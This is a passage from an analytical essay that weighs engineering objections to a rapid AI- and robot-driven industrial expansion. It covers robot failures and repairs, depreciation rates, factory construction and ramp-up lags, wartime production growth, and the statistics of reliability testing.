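| 50% | 11.4 months | over 21 months |
| 25% | 13 months | over 42 months |

Whether slow robots leave a machine idle depends on how many of them fit around it. If a factory can put three Kuavo robots at a machine that one worker used to load, the machine never has to wait to be loaded, and the extra robots cost little. If there is room for only one, the machine is idle more than half the time.

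In Binder's cases for plant utilisation, keeping every machine busy during existing shifts would raise growth from 0.56 a year to 0.72, and removing all stoppages would raise it to 1.26. Making robots and computing free would add only 0.05 at today's operating level.

The emergency case already allows for substantial downtime. If about 8 per cent of capital wears out each year, the growth formula implies that plants in this case produce about 65 per cent of what they could without interruption. Binder expects a robot economy to do better, because robots could carry out maintenance and change tools faster than human crews. That may be true under full automation, but the humanoids now in factories mostly load, sort and carry. People still replace worn cutting edges and clear tangled metal shavings in automated machining. If a robot meant to do this work were absent or clumsy, the expensive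 machine would stop as well as the robot.

The strength of the engineers' objection depends on how easily robots can be replaced and how much other equipment stops when they fail, as well as on how often they break down. Robots that are under repair half the time would barely delay an industrial explosion if they were cheap and easy to replace. Quite reliable robots could delay it much more if they worked in long production lines without buffers, or if each failure left a furnace or machine tool idle.

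### Repairs by robots, and faults they share

Replacing a faulty robot could be quick if the robots are interchangeable. In Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test*, Figure claims that a robot with a hardware or software problem can leave the work floor while another takes its place. The company also claims that a stuck robot can reset itself, which would reduce the time lost to task errors. Swapping modules such as forearms would shorten repairs if spares are in stock.

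In a fully automated economy, robots would also do the repairs. Suppose one robot works on each repair from start to finish. For every 200 hours that the robot in the first example works, another robot spends 10 hours repairing it. In every 210 hours, the average robot is therefore out of service for 10 hours, repairs other robots for 10 and has 190 left for production, or 90 per cent. If robots failed every 20 hours and repairs still took 10, they would have only 10 hours out of every 30 for production, and at an MTBF of 10 hours the fleet would spend all its working time on repairs. Robots only moderately reliable by factory standards would be far from that point, so having robots repair each other would reduce the fleet's production time only modestly.

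A fix for one robot can also help every other robot of the same design. Figure says it can send new software to its entire fleet at once, and that running more robots for longer exposed failures it had not seen at a smaller scale. Hardware fixes take longer. The forearm fix was a new design, which existing robots can get only if someone installs new parts.

Fixing each fault once is a strong advantage as long as new kinds of fault become rarer. If the fleet doubles every year and each robot keeps having new kinds of fault at the same rate, the number of faults to solve also doubles every year. The capacity to solve them would grow too if AI does the engineering, but some fixes would still need parts and repair time.

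Identical robots can also fail together, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. The calculations for spares and parallel machines assume that this doesn't happen. A bad software update could stop the working robots, the spares and the robots that would normally do the repairs. Shared computing carries a similar risk. Agility's software for managing fleets and their tasks runs in Amazon's cloud (Corpuz and Bogle, 2026, *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*), and in Binder's model the AI that controls every robot runs in data centres.

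A complete stoppage of one week a year would reduce annual output by only about 2 per cent, so an occasional software failure would hardly change the growth rate. Manufacturers can also reduce the risk by trying each update on a few robots first. A hidden hardware defect would be more serious, and fast growth makes it worse. If the fleet doubles every year, half the robots are less than a year old, so a defect that takes a year to appear would by then be in half the fleet. If the fleet grew by 3 per cent a year and robots lasted ten years, the defect would be in about 12 per cent of them.

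If the defective part were a forearm, replacing it in half the fleet would take almost nine months of forearm production at the current rate, leaving none for new robots. Alberto Rodriguez, who leads the development of Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid, gave a similar warning at the May conference. According to 머니투데이, he said that a company that builds hundreds of thousands of robots before making them reliable enough will find every one of them a headache. Using several designs with different parts would limit the damage, but it would lose some of the savings from mass production, and each fix would reach fewer robots.

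## Wear, maintenance and replacement

Repairs extend a machine's life, but it eventually wears out and has to be replaced. The objection from wear is that as an industry adds machines, a growing share of its output goes to maintaining and replacing them. Factories could then produce new equipment quickly while the total stock hardly grew.

In rich economies, most investment already goes to replacement. If a capital stock loses 8 per cent a year to wear and grows by 3 per cent, 8 of every 11 new machines are replacements. With the same wear, but at the growth rate of 79 per cent a year that Binder calculates for plants running emergency hours, only 8 of every 87 would be. A stock twice as large needs twice as many replacements but also produces twice as much, so the share of output used for replacement doesn't rise with the size of the stock. It rises only if machines wear out faster or produce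 less.

### What official depreciation includes

The owner of a lathe pays for oil, filters and small repairs every year. After perhaps 25 years the lathe is no longer worth repairing, and the owner replaces it. If a much better model comes out after ten years, the owner may scrap a lathe that still works, which economists call obsolescence.

US depreciation figures cover wear and obsolescence but not yearly maintenance costs. *Accounting for Obsolescence*, a paper on the US national accounts, gives the official definition of depreciation as the fall in the value of assets due to wear and tear, obsolescence, accidental damage and ageing. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates this fall from the resale prices of used equipment wherever it can. Maintenance affects the estimate only indirectly, because a machine that needs constant repairs sells for less.

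Maintenance costs appear elsewhere in the accounts. Spare parts and repair contracts count as purchases from other industries, and the pay of an industry's own technicians counts as labour. Binder's calculation therefore already includes the upkeep of ordinary machinery, with robots and computing replacing the technicians. It is less clear whether it includes the robots' own upkeep. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, firms buy robot bodies and pay for the electricity to run them, but Binder mentions no spare parts.

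If upkeep cost more than assumed, the effect would be the same as extra wear. If robot-run plants needed additional parts and repairs worth 10 per cent of their capital every year, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.69, and the doubling time would rise from ten and a half months to twelve.

Obsolescence differs from wear because an obsolete machine can still produce. Its owner gives it up only when something better would make more use of the space, power or materials. Binder points out that much of measured depreciation is obsolescence, which would disappear in his model because he holds technology fixed. Proponents who expect rapid invention can't assume that it disappears, but they can reply that owners would scrap working machines only when they gained by it. For humanoids, obsolescence may matter more than wear for some years, as BMW's planned switch to Figure's newer model suggests.

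### How fast equipment loses value

According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year and structures 2 to 4 per cent. BEA's detailed rates vary more widely.

| Type of capital | Service life in years | Loss of value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Metalworking machinery in metal production | 27 | 7.3% |
| Metalworking machinery in machinery making | 25 | 7.8% |
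| Metalworking machinery in vehicle making | 14 | 14.0% |
| Construction machinery, except tractors | 10 | 15.5% |
| Mining and oilfield machinery | 11 | 15.0% |
| Heavy trucks in most industries | 9 | 19.2% |
| Electrical transmission and industrial apparatus | 33 | 5.0% |
| Factory buildings | 31 | 3.1% |
| Electric power structures | 45 | 2.1% |

A machine that lasts 25 years loses more than a twenty-fifth of its value in the first year because resale prices fall fastest at the start. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis assumes that each type of asset loses a constant percentage of its remaining value each year.

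Machines that make other machines are among the more durable kinds of equipment, which supports the case for an industrial explosion. But the fastest-growing economy that proponents describe also does a lot of construction, and construction machinery lasts only about ten years.

Structures make up about half of the capital in that economy. The midpoints of Binder's ranges give an average loss of about 9 per cent a year. His own results imply 7 to 8 per cent, so 8 per cent is reasonable for rough calculations.

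The list of depreciation rates has no entry for robots, and the evidence behind it is old. Most of the service lives for equipment come from US Treasury studies of the 1970s to the 1990s, and those for factory buildings date from the 1960s and 1970s. The researchers who set most of the rates had good resale data for assets that made up 55 per cent of equipment spending in 1977 and 42 per cent of spending on nonresidential structures. For many other assets they had no data and applied an average.

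Canadian statisticians working from more recent sales of used assets have found that structures lose 6 to 8 per cent of their value a year, roughly twice the older American estimates. This correction would probably raise Binder's growth rate, although one might expect it to do the opposite. Statisticians estimate the capital stock by adding up past investment and subtracting depreciation. If they have subtracted too little, industry has less capital than they thought, and each unit of it produces more.

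Suppose investment has grown by 3 per cent a year for a long time, and the true depreciation rate is 10 per cent rather than the official 8. The capital stock is then about 15 per cent smaller than the official figure. Yearly output per unit of capital rises from 0.87 to 1.03, and growth from 0.79 to 0.93. Correcting the historical depreciation rate therefore raises the growth estimate, whereas a real increase in wear would lower it. Engineers who think official depreciation is too low don't help their case unless they also show that future machines would wear out sooner than past ones.

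### Running machines harder

Running plants day and night might wear machines out faster. BEA's depreciation rates apply per year of age, however many hours a machine works, and Binder uses them in his main calculation. He also tests the assumption that wear rises in proportion to output, which lowers growth by about 2.5 percentage points in the emergency case and about 9 points if plants never stop.

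In the emergency case, plants produce about 35 per cent more than they do now. If wear rises by the same proportion, it goes from a little over 7 per cent of capital a year to nearly 10. Plants that never stop would produce a little over twice as much as now, which would raise wear from 8 per cent to about 17. With free labour, the growth formula shows growth falling from 0.85 to about 0.83 in the emergency case and from 1.38 to 1.29 in the nonstop case. Doubling takes nine days longer with emergency hours and about two weeks longer without stoppages.

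Assuming that wear is proportional to output is probably too pessimistic for most structures. Binder notes that buildings and pipelines decay mainly through weather and corrosion, whether or not anyone uses them, while equipment with moving parts wears roughly in proportion to its output.

For some machines, however, it may be too optimistic to assume that wear rises only in proportion to output. A bearing that never cools down, or that nobody has time to grease, could wear out more than twice as fast when it works twice as much. If wear on all capital rose with the square of output, it would reach about 36 per cent a year in plants that never stop. Growth would then be 1.10 a year, and the doubling time would be seven and a half months instead of six. Even then, running without a break would give faster growth than emergency hours do, because the extra output is worth far more than the extra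 wear.

### How much wear would stop growth

In the one-good version of the emergency case, a unit of capital produces 0.87 of its own value a year. Wear reduces this by 0.08, so capital grows at a rate of 0.79 a year. Tripling wear to 0.24 lowers the growth rate to 0.63 and lengthens the doubling time from 10.5 months to 13.

Growth stops when wear reaches 87 per cent a year. Capital that makes 0.87 of its own value in a year takes about 14 months to replace itself, so an industry cannot grow if its capital, including buildings, lasts only 14 months on average. If buildings lasted as long as they do now and only equipment wore out faster, growth would stop when equipment lasted only seven months on average.

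The margin is much smaller if people consume a large share of output, as the table shows.

| Share of output reinvested | Doubling time, 8% wear | Doubling time, 24% wear | Average life of capital at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 months | 13 months | 14 months |
| Half | 23 months | 43 months | 2.3 years |
| One-fifth | 7.4 years | stock shrinks | 5.7 years |

Wear is therefore a strong objection only in combination with high consumption or with some other loss that cuts output per machine.

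Including other delays does not change the effect of wear much. With more expensive energy and time for building and installation, Binder's growth rate is 0.59. Tripling wear would lower it to roughly 0.47, and the economy would double in about 18 months instead of 14. The drop is a little smaller than before because each delay reduces growth less when growth is slower.

### How long a robot lasts

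Humanoids have worked in factories for only a few years at most, so any figure for their working life is a guess. A fleet of 100 would lose an average of 12 or 13 robots a year if each lasted eight years, and 100 a year if each lasted one.

Cutting a robot's lifespan from eight years to one makes replacement outlays eight times as high, but it only about doubles total outlays if the fleet is growing at 79 per cent a year. Such a fleet has to add 79 robots a year for every 100 in service, whatever their lifespan. With replacements, it needs about 92 new robots a year if they last eight years and 179 if they last one. For a fleet growing at only 3 per cent a year, the shorter lifespan would raise purchases from about 16 to 103, more than six times as many.

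If the robots in Binder's central case last about eight years, shortening their lifespan to one year would affect the whole economy about as much as doubling their price. Doubling the price adds less than four weeks to the time the economy takes to double.

This conclusion depends on robots being cheap. If robots and computing cost ten times as much and the trend in his results continued, doubling the outlay would lengthen the doubling time from 18 months to about 26 months. A one-year lifespan would therefore be a real obstacle if robots were expensive, but would hardly matter if they cost $30,000 each.

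A robot's parts also need not all wear out at once. In an invented example, a $30,000 humanoid has a $3,000 battery that lasts two years, $9,000 worth of hands and gearboxes that last one year, and a body and electronics worth $18,000 that last eight. Replacing each part when it fails costs $12,750 a year, compared with $30,000 for replacing the whole robot every year. For a fleet growing at a rate of 0.79 a year, total spending would be about a third higher than if every part lasted eight years. Under these assumptions, short-lived hands are affordable if someone can change them quickly and the supply of gearboxes keeps up.

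The last condition may be the hardest to meet. In this example, for every 100 robots in service, the fleet would need 179 sets of hands and gearboxes a year, 100 of them as replacements. If gearboxes limit robot production, as Epoch AI expects in the near term, replacing worn ones would use more than half the supply.

### A young stock

Fast growth also means that most machines are new. The table compares two stocks that both lose 8 per cent a year.

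| | Growth of 0.03 a year | Growth of 0.79 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 9 years | 14 months |
| Less than a year old | 10% | 58% |
| More than five years old | 58% | 1% |

BEA's method probably overstates how much productive capacity a stock this young would lose. A machine that loses 7.8 per cent of its value a year is worth a third less after five years, but it may still make as many parts as when it was new. The growth formula treats that loss of value as if a third of the machine had disappeared. BEA used to publish a figure for "discards", the original value of the assets that owners retired each year. For a fast-growing industry, discards would be far lower than depreciation.

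If every machine worked perfectly for ten years and then failed, the share of new machines needed as replacements would depend on how fast the industry was growing. In an industry that doubles every year, purchases ten years ago were about a thousandth of today's, so only about one new machine in a thousand would be a replacement. In an industry that grows by 3 per cent a year, purchases ten years ago were about three-quarters of today's, so most new machines would be replacements.

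Real machines fail at various ages, some soon after installation, so the true figure lies between this case and BEA's steady percentage. The exact figure makes little difference to the proponents' estimate, because removing wear altogether would raise growth only from 0.79 to 0.87 and shorten the doubling time by about a month.

Binder expects that, during the initial build-out, resources that now replace worn-out equipment would go into robots and automated factories instead. Existing capital would run down in the meantime, at a rate that depends on the type of asset. At BEA's depreciation rates, two years without replacement would take only about 4 per cent off the value of power structures, but more than a third off that of heavy trucks.

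The advantage of a young stock disappears when growth slows. Suppose the industry with ten-year machines doubles every year until it runs out of suitable sites, and then stops expanding. Half of its machines date from the final year of growth, so ten years later half of all its machines fail within a single year. That is five times the average replacement rate of a tenth per year. The industry was building machines even faster than this at the end of the boom, but its ability to do so again would depend on whether it had kept its idle machine-making plants in working order for nearly a decade.

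The share of output needed to replace worn-out capital after a slowdown depends on why growth slowed. If people choose to consume more, replacing 8 per cent of the capital each year takes about 9 per cent of output, and the rest is available for consumption. If ores get poorer or land gets scarce, each unit of capital produces less, so replacement takes a larger share. It takes half of output once yearly output has fallen from 0.87 of the value of capital to 0.16, and all of it at 0.08. The objection from wear is right in this second case, although most of the harm comes from the fall in output per machine.

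### Cheap machines that do not last

Another reply from proponents is Binder's claim, discussed in the interview with Moorhouse, that a fast-growing economy is better off with cheap, disposable infrastructure. Durability costs money at the start and brings its benefits later, and in an economy that doubles every year, later output is worth much less than output now.

For example, an owner can choose between two machines that each produce 60 a year. The durable one costs 100 and loses 5 per cent of its value a year, while the cheap one costs 75 and loses 20 per cent. The yearly cost of owning a machine is its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which it loses value. At 5 per cent interest, the durable machine costs 10 a year and the cheap one almost 19, so the durable one is better.

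An economy that reinvests everything should compare machines by how fast they can multiply. A durable machine that produces 60 per cent of its own value a year and loses 5 per cent to wear gives a growth rate of 55 per cent. A cheaper one that produces 80 per cent and loses 20 per cent gives 60 per cent, even though it wears out four times as fast. The two are equally good when capital earns 40 per cent a year, and the cheaper machine is better when capital earns more.

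The example assumes that giving up durability saves a quarter of the price, which will be true of only some equipment. A temporary factory shed can have thinner walls, but a crane has to bear its full load from the first day. A machine built to a lower standard might also make worse parts or break down more often, and the lost output would soon cancel the saving. If the cheap machine produced 55 a year instead of 60, its growth rate would fall to 0.53, below that of the durable one.

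The argument does show that high depreciation is poor evidence of slow growth, because owners in a fast-growing economy might choose cheap machines that wear out quickly. The choice would become a disadvantage when growth slowed, since an economy built from cheap machines has to use a quarter of its output to replace them, compared with a twelfth for durable ones. But the cheap machines would wear out within a few years, and their owners could then replace them with durable ones.

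## Building, commissioning and ramping up new factories

Most equipment in a fast-growing industry is new, which keeps wear low. But a new factory produces nothing until it is finished, and for months or years afterwards it usually produces less than its rated output. Engineers object that much of such an industry's capital would stand idle.

### From bare ground to full output

A factory starts with a site and permits. Builders then lay foundations and put up the structure. The owner orders equipment early because some machines take longer to make than the building takes to construct. Crews install the machines and connect power and water. During *commissioning*, engineers run each machine alone, then the whole line, and correct what doesn't work. The *ramp-up* follows the first saleable product. During this period, output rises to the planned rate, and *yield*, the share of products good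 enough to sell, also rises.

Tesla's Shanghai car plant is the standard example of fast construction. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says it took 168 days to build. According to PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020), these were working days, counted from permitting to final electrical work, or about six and a half months at six days a week. Caixin Global's *The Building of Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory* (2021) dates the approval to July 2018 and the building's completion to July 2019.

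| Months since construction began (January 2019) | Stage | Output |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | Approval to build | None |
| 6 | Building finished | None |
| 8 | Trial production | Trial cars |
| 12 | First cars handed over | About 1,000 a week |
| After 12 | Tesla's target for 2020 | 3,000 a week |

DW's *Tesla delivers first China-made Model 3* (2019) reported that Tesla handed over the first 15 cars from its Shanghai factory 357 days after construction began. Those cars went to Tesla employees, and Fortune's *Tesla Just Delivered Its First China-Built Cars in Shanghai* (2019) reported that customers would get theirs from January 2020.

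CleanTechnica's *Tesla Says Shanghai Gigafactory Already Producing 1,000 Model 3s Per Week* (2019) attributes the weekly figure to Tesla's China manager and reports him as saying that the plant had shown it could make 280 cars in a day. InsideEVs' *Tesla Gigafactory 3 Progress* (2020) converts this to almost 2,000 a week, which assumes the plant could keep up that rate seven days a week. An output of 1,000 a week was about a third of the plant's planned first-phase capacity of 150,000 cars a year, and this was a year into one of the fastest factory projects on record.

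Tesla's later projects in Shanghai followed a similar pattern. PMI reports that the main building for a second car, the Model Y, was finished less than five months after the expansion began. Tesla announced the Model Y programme in January 2020 but only started production at the end of that year. A separate Tesla plant nearby made its first product nine months after construction began, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*.

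Ramp-up is easy to leave out of build-time figures because a building has a clear completion date, while output may keep rising for years, and because firms tend to keep their yields secret. Epoch AI estimates that building a new factory takes six to nine months in China at best, usually ten to twelve, and two years or more in most Western countries. But its main example of the fastest case is a Shanghai factory that reached trial production in eight months, so the estimate covers the time until production can start and excludes the ramp-up to full output.

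The gap between a factory's target and its actual output can be very large for a new kind of product. Epoch AI reports that RoboFab, the American factory where Agility makes its humanoids, produces between 150 and 500 robots a year, at most 5 per cent of its target of 10,000. Some of this shortfall may reflect weak demand, since few customers yet have much use for humanoids.

### Why yield starts low

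In *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, Terwiesch and Xu (2004) attribute low early yields to the gap between a written process and what happens on the factory floor. Developers work out the process with highly trained staff, small batches and very precise equipment, while the factory has ordinary staff, large batches and machines that often cannot hold the same tolerances. For example, a chemical reaction that works with ten grams may behave differently with ten kilograms.

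Some of these differences would remain under full automation. Robots could all be as skilled as the developers' best technician, but a large vat would still heat less evenly than a flask.

Finding the causes of bad output also uses up production time. In *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, Christian Terwiesch and Roger Bohn model learning as deliberate experiments, which reduce output now to get better yields later. Running the line faster causes more defects. The conflict between experimenting and producing is worst when capacity is scarce, as it always is in an economy growing as fast as it can, because each lost hour is then expensive.

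Low yields waste materials as well as time. At a yield of 50 per cent, a plant uses twice as much material for each good product as it would at full yield. Bohn and Terwiesch, in *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes*, find that low yields can double costs or more than double them, and that costs alone can greatly understate the harm when capacity is short.

The output lost during a ramp-up depends on the shape of the curve. Terwiesch and Xu cite a model in which each halving of waste takes roughly the same effort. If a plant starts at 50 per cent yield and halves its waste every three months, it reaches 75 per cent after three months and 94 per cent after nine. Over the whole ramp-up it loses about two months of full output, compared with six months for a plant whose output rises steadily from zero to full over a year.

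### Three plants that ran late

Tesla had already learned to make the Model 3 in California, which probably helped in Shanghai. The Californian line had a much harder start, although it was in an existing car plant. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, planned to reach 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017. Tesla reached that rate at the end of June 2018, almost a year after the first cars. By then it had removed some of the robots and set up an extra assembly line in a tent. In April 2018 Musk wrote that excessive automation had been a mistake.

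Critics of automation often cite the Tesla case, but its relevance here is limited because full automation assumes robots that can do what Tesla's workers did when the machines failed. The case does show that a new line can take a year to reach its planned rate even when the building already exists and the company urgently needs the cars.

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had the opposite problem in Arizona. It began building its first plant there in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024, then postponed the start to 2025 because it lacked workers skilled in installing the equipment. In the end, volume production began in late 2024, and the company said yields were comparable to those in Taiwan. Construction and installation took more than three years, but TSMC was using a process it already knew and seems to have had little trouble with yield.

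Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker, finished much of its factory in Skellefteå but never got production close to the planned rate. The plant made its first battery cell in December 2021. In 2023 it produced less than 1 per cent of its nominal capacity of 16 gigawatt-hours a year, and the company went bankrupt in Sweden in March 2025.

A failure like Northvolt's does more harm than a delay, because the capital never produces what its owners paid for. If a tenth of all new capital were wasted this way, growth in the one-good version of Binder's emergency case would fall from 0.79 to 0.70 a year, and the doubling time would rise from ten and a half months to about twelve. An industry could therefore survive quite a few such failures if other plants made the same product.

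### How much a delay slows growth

Proponents accept that building factories takes time. Forethought says an industrial explosion would be slower than an intelligence explosion partly because making robots takes longer. The growth calculation depends on the average delay before capital produces anything, which differs from the time a project takes.

Builders use materials gradually. In a plant that takes a year to build, the foundations sit unused for a year, while the last light fittings go in just before construction ends. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore counts half the construction time as lag. It counts commissioning time in full, because by then the whole plant is in place but not yet producing. It counts a steady one-year ramp-up as about six months, because the plant loses as much output as if it sat idle for six months and then started at the full rate.

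Suppose all capital has the same lag L, in years, and would grow at 0.79 a year without it. With wear already subtracted from the 0.79, the lag equation for the growth rate g becomes

**g × e^(gL) = 0.79**

| Lag | An example of a plant with this lag | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Produces at once | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| 6 months | One-year build, full output from the first day | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
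| 1 year | One-year build, one-year ramp-up | 0.49 | 1.4 years |
| 2 years | Two-year build, six months' commissioning, one-year ramp-up | 0.37 | 1.9 years |
| 3 years | Three-year build, six months' commissioning, two-year ramp-up | 0.31 | 2.2 years |

(The equation applies the lag only to expansion, as Binder does. If replacement machines had to wait too, a two-year lag would add another month or so to the doubling time.)

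Each month of lag adds about half a month to the doubling time. The table shows that an industry whose factories take three years to start producing can still double in less than three years. Builders start new plants every month without waiting for earlier ones to finish, so some are always nearing completion.

Binder claims that with construction delays the economy still doubles in "well under two years". By this equation, the doubling time reaches two years only if the average lag is about 2.4 years. If mining and energy also become more expensive, so that growth starts from 0.70, a lag of two years is enough to make the doubling time two years. The average lag would be close to these limits in an economy made up entirely of plants like TSMC's in Arizona, but not in one made up of plants like the Shanghai factory.

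### Binder's lag table

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses separate lags for structures and equipment because putting up a building takes longer than getting a lathe delivered. The table shows some of the paper's growth rates as doubling times in months, without the extra cost of mining and energy.

| Equipment lag | Structures: none | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
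| 5 weeks | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 17 |
| 3 months | 12 | 13 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| 6 months | 13 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 18 |

Structures make up about half of the capital, so a two-year lag for structures alone slows growth about as much as a one-year lag for everything.

Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could build factories in three to six months, which by his half-time rule would mean lags of only two or three months. His main estimate uses a six-month lag for structures, so it leaves some room for commissioning. The one-month lag he uses for equipment is harder to defend, because machines also sit partly idle while a plant ramps up. Adding a steady one-year ramp-up to both lags would lengthen the doubling time from about 13 months to 16.

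In Shanghai, builders installed the structure's materials over about half a year, and the line was still running at a third of capacity in December. By then, the average wait since installation was about nine months, whereas halving a six-month build time gives an estimate of three. Binder's figure of six months is closer but still too short, even for this unusually fast project.

The official tables include some new plants running below capacity, but there were few of them in 2017. If every plant ramps up steadily over a year, about 5 per cent of potential output is lost when capital grows by 3 per cent a year. At a growth rate of 0.5 a year, about 24 per cent is lost, because far more of the stock is new. Extrapolating from today's mature factories therefore misses most of this lost output.

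### Equipment orders and the slowest plants

Equipment can take a long time to arrive without tying up much capital. Binder gives lead times of a few weeks for standard machines and over a year for some specialised ones. If a machine takes three months to make and its buyer waits 18, the order spends the other 15 months in a queue. During that time the buyer can invest the money elsewhere, unless they have already spent it on a building that stands empty until the machine arrives.

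A long queue for machines mainly means that the industry making them is too small for the demand. Such queues matter a great deal at the start of an industrial explosion, when everybody wants machine tools at once. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, that industry is already the right size, so the only delay left is the time it takes to make, deliver and install the machines.

Chipmaking is the strongest case for long delays. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States, estimates that a leading-edge plant takes two to four years to build. The machines that print the finest circuits have lead times of 12 to 18 months. Assembling one takes four or five months, or seven to nine with installation, so about half the lead time seems to be spent queueing and waiting for parts. Reaching good yields then takes another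 year or two at the leading edge, partly because a single batch of wafers can spend months in production.

The engineer guesses that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed, even with capable humanoid robots, would raise the growth of chip output only from 7 per cent a year to about 9 over the next two or three years. That is reasonable for this period, but mostly because a chip plant takes at least that long to build, so nearly all the capacity that could open in time is already under construction. The guess is therefore weak evidence about growth in the following decade.

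A long lag in a small industry slows the whole economy's growth only slightly. Suppose chip plants were 2 per cent of all capital and had a lag of four years, while everything else had a lag of six months. The economy would double in a little over 15 months, instead of the 14 it would take if chip plants also had a six-month lag. This supports Binder's reply to readers that chips need only a small share of capital.

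But his reply also assumes that people start enough chip plants years in advance. At that growth rate the economy would be almost nine times as large after four years, so builders would have to plan for almost nine times today's demand. If investors started only enough plants for current demand, or misjudged which chips robots would use, a chip shortage could hold back everything that uses them until the next plants opened. AI planners might forecast demand better than people do, but chip output in the first few years would still depend on plants that people had already begun.

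### What wartime production shows

Wars have made industries grow much faster than in peacetime. Epoch AI compares the yearly growth of several kinds of production before and after a sudden rise in demand. The last two columns convert its figures to doubling times.

| Production | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 3.1 years | 8 months |
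| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 2.5 years | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 times | No growth | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 times | No growth | 16 months |

Epoch AI concludes that in the most comparable cases, demand shocks multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. From this it estimates that robotic arms, drones and other established types of robot could reach doubling times of 10 to 16 months. In a discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a commenter noted that even wartime industry fell just short of growing tenfold a year for five years.

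These cases are good evidence against the idea that heavy industry cannot double in a year. People built those tanks and planes with 1940s technology, and they had to train many of the workers first. The cases are weaker evidence that all of industry could double at once. American car makers converted existing factories, so they avoided most of the construction time. They also relied on steelworks and power stations that did not have to double along with tank production.

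Synthetic rubber is more relevant because its makers had almost nothing to convert. They needed four years to build the industry, even with government money and wartime urgency. Growth of 4.65 times a year is also less impressive when it starts close to zero. An industrial explosion would begin partly like tank production, with old plants to convert, and become more like synthetic rubber as those ran out, although by then it would have many more robots to build new factories.

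### What could shorten each stage

Working around the clock shortens construction and installation, but not every step. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, though builders can work on other parts of the site in the meantime. The gain for growth is fairly small. Cutting construction from a year to six months reduces the lag for structures from six months to three, and in Binder's table this shortens the doubling time by less than a month. A shorter ramp-up would help more, because it also puts the equipment to full use sooner.

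Converting an old factory avoids the need to find a site and put up a building. Epoch AI estimates that refitting a complete American car plant takes six to ten months, compared with two years or more for building a new one. In China, where new plants can go up in six to nine months, this advantage mostly disappears. The owner of a converted factory still has to install, commission and ramp up the new production line, as Tesla found in California. The supply of old factories is also limited, so if industry doubles every year, converting every suitable plant would supply only the early part of the expansion.

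Copying a proven plant shortens design, commissioning and ramp-up. The chipmaker Intel adopted this approach around 1991 and called it "copy exactly". Its production plants use the same equipment and settings as the plant where engineers developed the process, and nobody may change anything until yields are high. Data in Terwiesch and Xu show that yields dropped after Intel transferred an earlier process without this rule, while a later process transferred under the rule continued along the development plant's yield curve. The two processes also differed in other ways, and Intel's foundation helped to fund the research, but exact copying is a convincing explanation for the difference in yields.

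Copying would suit an industry that builds the same kinds of factory repeatedly, particularly if AI could transfer everything learned at one plant to its copies. Binder's main calculation already holds production methods fixed, so assuming that factories are copied adds no further restriction. Copying would help least with the first plant of each kind, where someone still has to find out what works and run any tests the product needs.

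The disadvantage is that copied plants use old technology. An equipment seller quoted by Terwiesch and Xu complained that Intel had some of the most outdated machines in the business. In their model, freezing the process makes most sense when demand is growing steeply and engineers understand the process poorly at first. Both conditions would hold for many products in an industrial explosion. Builders might therefore do best to copy factories designed for human workers for a while, even after AI had designed better ones. This would delay some of the gains that proponents expect from redesigning factories for robots.

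## Physical tests that take calendar time

Before a company builds millions of a new robot, it has to know that the gearboxes will last. Engineers object that some of this knowledge comes only from running real hardware for a long time. An AI might design a better bearing in an afternoon, but if the only way to show that the bearing lasts five years is to run it for five years, more thinking won't shorten the test.

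The strength of this objection depends on how machines fail. Some failures have chance causes, such as a power surge or a loose screw in a joint, and can happen to a machine of any age. Others develop slowly within a single machine as its metal parts wear away, corrode, stretch under a steady load (*creep*) or crack after many repeated loads (*fatigue*).

### Chance failures

Suppose a company wants to show that its robots have a mean time between failures (MTBF) of at least 10,000 hours. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour, a robot with an MTBF of θ hours has a probability of e^(−t/θ) of working for t hours without a failure. *Reliability Test Planning Guidance*, from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), uses this formula to calculate that a howitzer with an MTBF of 62.5 hours has a 75 per cent chance of completing an 18-hour mission.

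To be 90 per cent confident, the company has to run its robots for so long that robots with an MTBF of only 10,000 hours would have just a 10 per cent chance of getting through without a failure:

**t = −ln(0.1) × 10,000 ≈ 23,000 machine-hours**

A single robot would need more than two and a half years to finish the test. But if the risk of failure is constant, only the total running time matters. Reliability Analytics Corporation's *MTBF Test Time Calculation* explains that one unit running for 100 hours is equivalent to ten units running for 10 hours each. A hundred robots would therefore finish in less than ten days.

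Manufacturers can report a better reliability figure from the same test by lowering the confidence level. At 50 per cent confidence, the same claim requires only 6,900 machine-hours of testing. PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations*, a software manual, says that engineers often use the 50 per cent estimate but should interpret it very carefully.

A test that allows no failures is short, but it rejects many good robots. Robots with an MTBF of 20,000 hours, twice the requirement, would fail it about two-thirds of the time. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US defence centre for test statistics, describes a rule that allows one failure in a test lasting three times the required MTBF and gives 80 per cent confidence. By the same arithmetic, a drone with twice the required MTBF would still fail that test 44 per cent of the time.

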